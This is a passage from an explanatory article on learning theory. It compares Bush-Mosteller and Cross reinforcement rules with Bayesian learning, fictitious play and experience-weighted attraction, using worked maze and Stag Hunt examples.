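| Perturbed automaton | A probability for each action | Constant learning rate | No, because it sometimes acts at random |
| Q-learning | An estimated value for each action, in each situation if there are several | Grows with the gap between the payoff and the estimate | Only if it stops exploring |
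| Policy gradient with softmax | A preference for each action | Becomes very small near certainty | Not permanently, but it can stay close to one action for a long time |

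## How does it differ from learning that maximises expected utility?

All the rules compared so far turn payoffs into choices without a model of where the payoffs come from. A learner that maximises expected utility starts from beliefs about its situation and uses each observation to revise them. It needs four things that the Bush-Mosteller learner does without:

- a list of possible *states*, meaning ways the world might be;
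- a probability for each state, which expresses how strongly the learner believes in it;
- a rule for revising these probabilities;
- the payoff of every action in every state.

### Bayesian learning in the maze

Suppose a rat knows that one arm of the maze holds food 80% of the time and the other 40%, but not which is which. It starts by giving each of the two possible states, left arm better or right arm better, a probability of 0.5. In *Bayesian learning*, it multiplies each state's probability by the chance of its latest observation in that state, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If it finds food on the left, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so its belief that the left arm is better rises to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

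| Observation | Chance if left is better | Chance if right is better | New belief that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Left arm empty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Food on the right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Right arm empty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

Finding an arm empty changes the belief more than finding food does, because an empty arm is three times as likely in one state as in the other, while food is only twice as likely. A reward-inaction learner ignores failures, which are the most informative trials in this maze.

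After finding food on the left, the Bayesian rat expects a payoff of 0.67 from the left arm and 0.53 from the right, so it goes left with certainty on the next trial. A Cross learner with an initial probability of 0.5 of going left and a learning rate of 0.2 would go left with probability 0.6.

A rat that knows less needs a longer list of states. If it considers every possible success rate for an arm equally likely at first, then after s successes in n visits it expects the next visit to succeed with probability

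(s + 1)/(n + 2).

A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior estimates the probability of success as 0.5 after one success in two visits, and another failure lowers the estimate to 0.4. After 100 successes in 200 visits the estimate is also 0.5, but another failure lowers it only to 0.498.

A learner that maximises expected utility can still get stuck on the worse option. Suppose the rat knows that the right arm succeeds 45% of the time but knows nothing about the left, so it puts the left arm's chance of success at 50% and tries that arm first. If the arm is empty, its estimate falls to 33%, and a rat that considers only its next meal goes right for ever, because nothing it finds there will change its estimate for the left arm. If the left arm in fact succeeds 80% of the time, at least one rat in five makes this mistake. A rat that also cares about later meals would give the left arm more chances,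 but it too may give up on that arm if it values later meals less than earlier ones.

### Fictitious play and the Cross rule over the same five rounds

*Fictitious play* applies the same approach to games. The player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as in the past, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff on that assumption. Dridi and Lehmann (2014), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, class a slightly randomised version as Bayesian learning. The player's beliefs are those of a Bayesian who thinks that the opponent chooses each action with a fixed but unknown probability, and who starts as if it had already seen a few of the opponent's choices.

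The Stag Hunt described earlier shows how learning that maximises expected utility differs from the Cross rule. A player who hunts the stag gets 4 if the other player does too and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if not. If the other player hunts the stag with probability q, the expected payoffs are 4q for the stag and 1 + 2q for a hare, so the stag is better when q is above 0.5.

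Suppose the fictitious player starts as if it had seen the other hunt one stag and one hare, and hunts a hare whenever the expected payoffs are equal. The other player then hunts stag, hare, hare, stag and stag. The last column shows a Cross learner that happens to make the same five choices. It starts at 0.5, divides its payoffs by 4 and has a learning rate of 0.5.

| Round | Player's choice | Other's choice | Payoff | Belief that the other will hunt the stag | Fictitious play's next choice | Cross learner's probability of stag |
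|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 1/2 | Hare | 0.500 |
| 1 | Hare | Stag | 3 | 2/3 | Stag | 0.313 |
| 2 | Stag | Hare | 0 | 1/2 | Hare | 0.313 |
| 3 | Hare | Hare | 1 | 2/5 | Hare | 0.273 |
| 4 | Hare | Stag | 3 | 1/2 | Hare | 0.171 |
| 5 | Hare | Stag | 3 | 4/7 | Stag | 0.107 |

By the end, the fictitious player hunts the stag, while the Cross learner hunts hares 89% of the time. In rounds 1, 4 and 5, the player earned 3 from a hare when the stag would have brought 4. The Cross learner treats the 3 as a success and becomes more likely to hunt hares again. The fictitious player already knew the payoff table, so it learns only that the other player hunted the stag, which is a reason to do the same.

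Using information better did not improve the result in these five rounds. The fictitious player earned 10 in total, while always hunting hares would have earned 11 and always hunting the stag would have earned 12. The fictitious player kept responding to the other player's past choices just as those choices changed.

This weakness matters most when both players learn, because neither plays with fixed odds. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use fictitious play, the frequencies of their choices approach an equilibrium. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which these frequencies cycle forever. Fictitious play is also easy to predict. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows a player is using it can work out each choice in advance and win every round.

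Choosing partly at random removes that danger. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) reports that fairly simple rules protect a player well against the worst case if the player sees opponents' strategies after each round and meets a new anonymous opponent each time. Under these conditions, even a simple rule can use much more information than the player's own payoffs.

### What makes an environment hard to model?

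Kulkarni and Brunswicker write that people rely on simple aspiration-based learning instead of maximising utility, particularly where it is almost impossible to form a coherent model of the environment. They are describing how people behave, which leaves open whether the simple rule also earns more in such environments. That depends on why the environments are hard to model.

One obstacle to maximising expected utility is not knowing the payoffs, which is why Flood turned to learning rules. Without a payoff table, a player using fictitious play could count the other player's choices but would not know how to reply to them.

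Not seeing the opponent's choices matters less if the player knows the payoffs, because it may be able to infer those choices from the payoff it receives. In the Stag Hunt, each of the four outcomes gives the player a different payoff, so a player that receives 3 for hunting a hare can infer that the other hunted the stag. A player that doesn't know the payoffs can't make this inference.

The number of states can also become unmanageable. Suppose a player in a game with two actions believes that the opponent's choice depends only on the result of the previous round. There are four possible results, and the opponent can respond to each in two ways, so there are 16 possible strategies. If the opponent's choice depends on the last two rounds, there are 65,536, and with three rounds there are about 18 quintillion. Atkinson and Suppes thought the best strategy against an unknown opponent was so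 hard to find mathematically that they could hardly expect their students to use it. The Cross learner stores one probability for each of its actions, however complicated the opponent is.

### When the best action changes

The environment can also change while the learner is learning about it. Suppose food has always been in the left arm, a rat goes left with probability 0.99, and the experimenter then permanently moves all the food to the right arm.

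A reward-inaction rat learns nothing from the empty left arm, so its probability of going right stays at 0.01 until it first happens to go right. This takes 100 trials on average, and about 13% of rats need more than 200. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first success raises the probability only to 0.109. The rat needs seven successes before it prefers the right arm, which takes about 125 trials on average from the time the food moved.

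For a reward-penalty rat with the same learning rate, finding the left arm empty and finding food on the right each multiply the probability of going left by 0.9. This probability therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.53 after six trials and to 0.47 after seven, whichever way the rat turns on each trial.

How quickly a maximiser switches arms depends on whether it believes the food can move. Suppose it believes that each arm has a fixed success rate, and it has found food on all 100 of its left turns and not on its single right turn. Its estimates are 101/102 for the left arm and 1/3 for the right. After f empty visits to the left arm, its estimate for that arm is 101/(102 + f), which first falls below 1/3 when f reaches 202. A maximiser that knows the food is always in exactly one arm, and sometimes moves, needs only one empty visit to switch.

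| Learner | Trials before it prefers the right arm |
|---|---|
| Maximiser that knows the food can move | 1 |
| Reward-penalty, learning rate 0.1 | 7 |
| Maximiser that gives recent visits more weight | 11 |
| Reward-inaction, learning rate 0.1 | About 125 on average |
| Maximiser that believes the odds are fixed | 202 |

The third learner in the table updates its estimates as a Q-learner does, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each unrewarded visit to the left arm multiplies its estimate for that arm by 0.9, and the estimate falls below 1/3 after 11 such visits. So the reward-penalty rat's advantage over the maximiser with fixed beliefs comes mostly from forgetting, which a learner with beliefs can also do.

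When success is a matter of chance, forgetting can make a rat find food less often. In the maze with success rates of 80% and 40%, if the arms never change, a reward-penalty rat finds food on only 70% of trials in the long run, instead of 80%. If the arms swap every 50 trials and the learning rate is 0.2, the rat misses about 1.25 more meals per swap, which only lowers its success rate to about 67.5%. A rat locked in on one arm averages 60%, since its arm is the better one only half the time.

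The claim that the simple rule does better in hard environments is therefore only partly true. Reward-penalty beats a maximiser whose model wrongly rules out change, but not one whose model allows for it, and reward-inaction does badly after a change.

### Matching as a way to limit regret

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon questioned whether a sensible person in the lamp-guessing task would maximise expected reward. In *A Comparison of Game Theory and Learning Theory* (1956), he derived probability matching from the assumption that people try to limit their *regret*, the gap between what they received and what the best choice would have brought. People in these experiments did not know the odds, or even that the odds were constant.

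A simple version of the argument uses the left lamp, which lights on 70% of trials. Guessing "left" every time is wrong on 30% of trials, and guessing "right" every time is wrong on 70%. Suppose a cautious person treats 0.3 and 0.7 as the regret each guess could cause, and wants to limit the regret in either case. If they guess "left" with probability p, the two regrets are 0.3p and 0.7(1 − p). The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.7.

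For any failure rates c₁ and c₂, the same calculation gives p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂), the point where the reward-penalty rule balances. At p = 0.7 the worst regret is 0.21, compared with 0.3 for always guessing "left".

Simon's result shows that matching can be rational given some goals and beliefs, but it makes sense only for someone who treats the lamps almost as a hostile opponent. If the odds are constant, matching only leads to more wrong guesses than always choosing the more frequent lamp. The derivation also doesn't show that people reason this way, because a linear learner reaches the same frequency without calculating regret.

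### Which rules improve in every environment?

A learner that can't model its environment might at least want a rule that never makes it worse off on average. Börgers and colleagues studied two criteria for such rules. Monotonicity, described earlier, requires the best actions to gain probability. *Absolute expediency* requires the learner's expected payoff to rise from each trial to the next in every fixed environment, unless all the actions it uses already have the same expected payoff.

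Such rules must be linear in payoffs because they have to work in every environment. Suppose the left arm always pays 0.5, while the right arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so both have the same average payoff. If a rule moved the learner towards the right arm on average, it would still do so if that arm paid very slightly less, and the learner's expected payoff would then fall. The same argument rules out an average move towards the left arm. The rule must therefore produce no average movement, so its response to 0.5 must lie exactly halfway between its responses to 0 and 1. The same must hold for every other gamble, which is possible only if the response is a linear function of the payoff.

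A Cross rule that used the square of each payoff would fail the test. A safe arm that always pays 0.6 would count as 0.36, while a risky arm that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise would still count as 0.5. The learner would drift towards the risky arm, although that arm pays less on average.

A linear rule can still shift choice towards the worse action. The reward-penalty rule with equal learning rates, for example, is linear in a payoff of 0 or 1. If both arms are always empty, a rat that usually goes left is mostly punished for going left, so its probability of going left drifts towards 0.5. It would drift in the same way if the left arm very occasionally held food, even though left would then be the better arm. A rule that always improves must therefore produce no average movement when every action gives the same payoff. Oyarzun and Sarin call such rules *impartial*.

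Combining the two conditions for a learner with two actions leaves a simple formula. If the learner takes an action with probability x and receives u, the probability of that action must change by

(1 − x)(v + wu),

where v and w are the same for both actions, though they may depend on the current choice probabilities. The number w has to be positive. The Cross rule has v = 0 and w = θ.

If v is negative, low payoffs act as punishments, so the formula allows something like an aspiration level. But a punishment lowers the chosen action's probability, x, in proportion to 1 − x, whereas in the Bush-Mosteller aspiration version it lowers it in proportion to x. This difference removes the push towards 0.5. If both actions are equally disappointing, the learner takes the first with probability x and lowers its probability in proportion to 1 − x. It takes the second with probability 1 − x and lowers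 that action's probability in proportion to x, so the two effects cancel on average.

Under the Cross rule, the expected payoff rises on each trial by

θ × the sum of xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)² over all the actions.

The expected improvement is the learning rate multiplied by the variance of the actions' average payoffs, which can't be negative. For the rat that goes left half the time in the 80% and 40% maze, it is 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008. Börgers and colleagues found some necessary and some sufficient conditions for absolute expediency. *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules* (Oyarzun, 2014) completed the description by writing the expected improvement of any such rule in terms of squares and products of the relative payoffs, as in this formula.

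### The best rule for the next trial

Börgers and colleagues also show that, with two actions, one absolutely expedient rule dominates all the others. The formula above suggests that the best rule makes w as large as possible while keeping every probability between 0 and 1, because the expected improvement on the next trial is proportional to w. At x = 0.5, this gives v = −1 and w = 2. With these values, a rat that finds food becomes certain to return to the same arm, and one that finds an empty arm becomes certain to switch.

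In the 80% and 40% maze, 70% of rats would go left after one trial of such learning and 30% right, raising their expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.68. But no rat would change again, because certainty is an absorbing state under every impartial rule. A slow Cross learner gains only a little on each trial, but its expected payoff usually ends up near 0.8. Improvement from one trial to the next is therefore a poor guide to long-run performance.

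Learners with beliefs can fail the same test merely because they are correcting mistaken estimates. Suppose a rat chooses each arm with probability proportional to that arm's average payoff so far. The averages are 0.3 for the left arm and 0.9 for the right, although both arms now always pay 0.6. Visiting the left arm raises its average and visiting the right arm lowers its average, so the rat becomes more likely to go left either way. The same would happen if the left arm paid 0.59, but the rat's expected payoff would then fall slightly. Oyarzun and Sarin show that such rules can't pass the test at every moment in every environment, but note that these rules can still approach the choices of an expected utility maximiser in the long run.

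The guarantee also holds only if the environment stays the same. In a game, a Cross learner's expected payoff can fall because the other player is learning too, as happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Attitudes to risk

In expected utility theory, a person's attitude to risk depends on the shape of their utility function. If the second $100 adds less utility than the first, they prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing. A payoff learner has no preferences over known gambles, but the shape of its response to payoffs plays a similar role, as in the earlier square-root example from Oyarzun and Sarin.

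The Cross rule is neutral towards risk because its response is linear in the payoff. Under the Roth-Erev urn rule, the response to a payoff u is u/(T + u), where T is the number of balls in the urn, and this flattens out as u grows. If the urn holds two balls, the response to an action that always pays 1 is 1/3, while the average response to one that pays 2 half the time and 0 otherwise is 1/4, so the player drifts towards the safe action. With 200 balls, the responses are 0.498% and 0.495%, and the player has become almost neutral.

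If every reward has the same effect, as in the reward-inaction rule, the learner responds only to how often an action succeeds. A rat that finds one food pellet on 60% of left turns and ten pellets on 50% of right turns would drift towards turning left, although right turns provide more than eight times as much food on average.

Oyarzun and Sarin also examine a rule that the organisation theorist James March studied in 1996, in which a gain of x multiplies the probability of the other action by (1 − α)ˣ. If α is 0.2, one pellet multiplies it by 0.8 and two pellets by 0.64, the same as two successive single-pellet rewards. Choosing an arm that holds either two pellets or none, with equal chances, multiplies the other arm's probability by 0.82 on average, so the rat drifts towards an arm that always holds one. If March's learner takes small enough steps, it will with high probability end up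 making the same choice as a maximiser with the utility function −e^(−bx), where b is the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − α). Economists use this function for people whose dislike of a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are.

Oyarzun and Sarin prove a general version of this result. For any continuous utility function, a slow Cross learner that uses the utility of each payoff in place of the payoff itself will probably end up with the action that maximises expected utility. The learner needs no beliefs, but the odds must stay fixed and it must start with some chance of taking the best action. The result applies to people who learn about unknown odds from experience, not to people who are told the odds.

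### Joining beliefs and reinforcement

Fictitious play is closer to reinforcement than it looks, because a player can imitate it without forming any beliefs, by adding up the payoffs each action would have given in every past round. In the five rounds of the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag would have given 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12, and hunting a hare would have given 11. The averages, 2.4 and 2.2 per round, equal the expected payoffs against an opponent who hunts the stag 60% of the time, as this one did.

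Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a model on this connection. *Experience-weighted attraction*, or EWA, gives each action a score called an attraction. After each round,

new attraction = [φ × N × old attraction + weight × payoff]/(1 + ρN).

Here N measures past experience, and the next round uses 1 + ρN in its place. φ sets how much of the old attraction the player remembers, and ρ determines whether attractions behave more like totals or averages. The payoff is what the action earned or would have earned, and its weight is 1 if the player took that action and δ otherwise. The player is more likely to choose an action with a higher attraction, usually according to the same exponential formula that Q-learners use.

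The table gives the attractions after the five rounds for three values of δ. It uses the simplest case, where φ is 1, ρ is 0, N starts at 1 and both attractions start at 0.

| Weight on the action not taken (δ) | Attraction of the stag | Attraction of a hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reinforcement) | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 1 (belief learning) | 12 | 11 |

Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest, which helps to answer the objection that it fits better only because it has more parameters. Their estimates of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, and their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, which means that a payoff people missed had about half the effect of one they received. They generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, though belief models predicted better in some *constant-sum* games,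 where the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, reviews later work and concludes that EWA predicts people's choices better than its rivals in most cases.

This evidence counts against the idea that people respond only to payoffs they have received, but it doesn't test the Bush-Mosteller rule. The reinforcement version of EWA stores a score for each action, as Roth-Erev does, whereas Bush-Mosteller updates choice probabilities directly. Dridi and Lehmann list a "linear operator" among EWA's special cases and cite Bush and Mosteller for it, but that operator also updates scores. Testing the original rule requires fitting it separately, as Horita and colleagues did.

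Guo uses EWA to show how the weight people give to missed payoffs affects a group's behaviour. In the model, people in a network earn more when they choose the same option as their neighbours. Those who pay little attention to missed payoffs judge an option by whether it satisfies them, not by comparison with the alternative. If failing to match a neighbour lowers their payoff only slightly, they may be content with an option that is not their best reply, so the group can settle into patterns that are not Nash equilibria. If it lowers their payoff a lot, their dissatisfaction can destabilise some patterns that are equilibria.

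### How defenders of utility maximisation can reply

EWA with δ above zero assumes that players know, or can guess, what the other actions would have paid. When they do know, a defender of utility maximisation can call learning from experience alone wasteful. If a sign at the entrance to the maze gave the success rates as 80% and 40%, a person who could read it would go to the better arm on the first trial. A Cross learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that started at 0.5 and followed its expected motion would get about seven fewer meals than that person while it learned to choose the better arm. A few learners with the same rate and starting point would settle permanently on the worse arm.

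The waste is greater in games, where a change in payoffs can make experience out of date. If someone announced that hares would be worth nothing from now on, the fictitious player in the Stag Hunt would hunt the stag in the next round. After the five rounds in the table, the Cross learner would still hunt hares 89% of the time, and each hare hunt that earned nothing would leave that probability unchanged.

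A defender of maximisation can also reply that a maximiser that doesn't know the payoffs can assign probabilities to different payoff tables, and to the possibility that the payoffs will change. It can also take account of the effort of calculating, and use a simple rule when a better answer isn't worth that effort. On this view, the maximiser that needed 202 trials to leave the empty arm was slow because it had a bad model, not because it maximised expected utility.

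This reply works only if the learner thinks of the right possibilities in advance. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each state, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the learner observes. The maximiser that assumed fixed odds eventually left the empty left arm without discovering that the food had moved. It concluded from 100 successes and 202 failures that the arm had always been a poor one.
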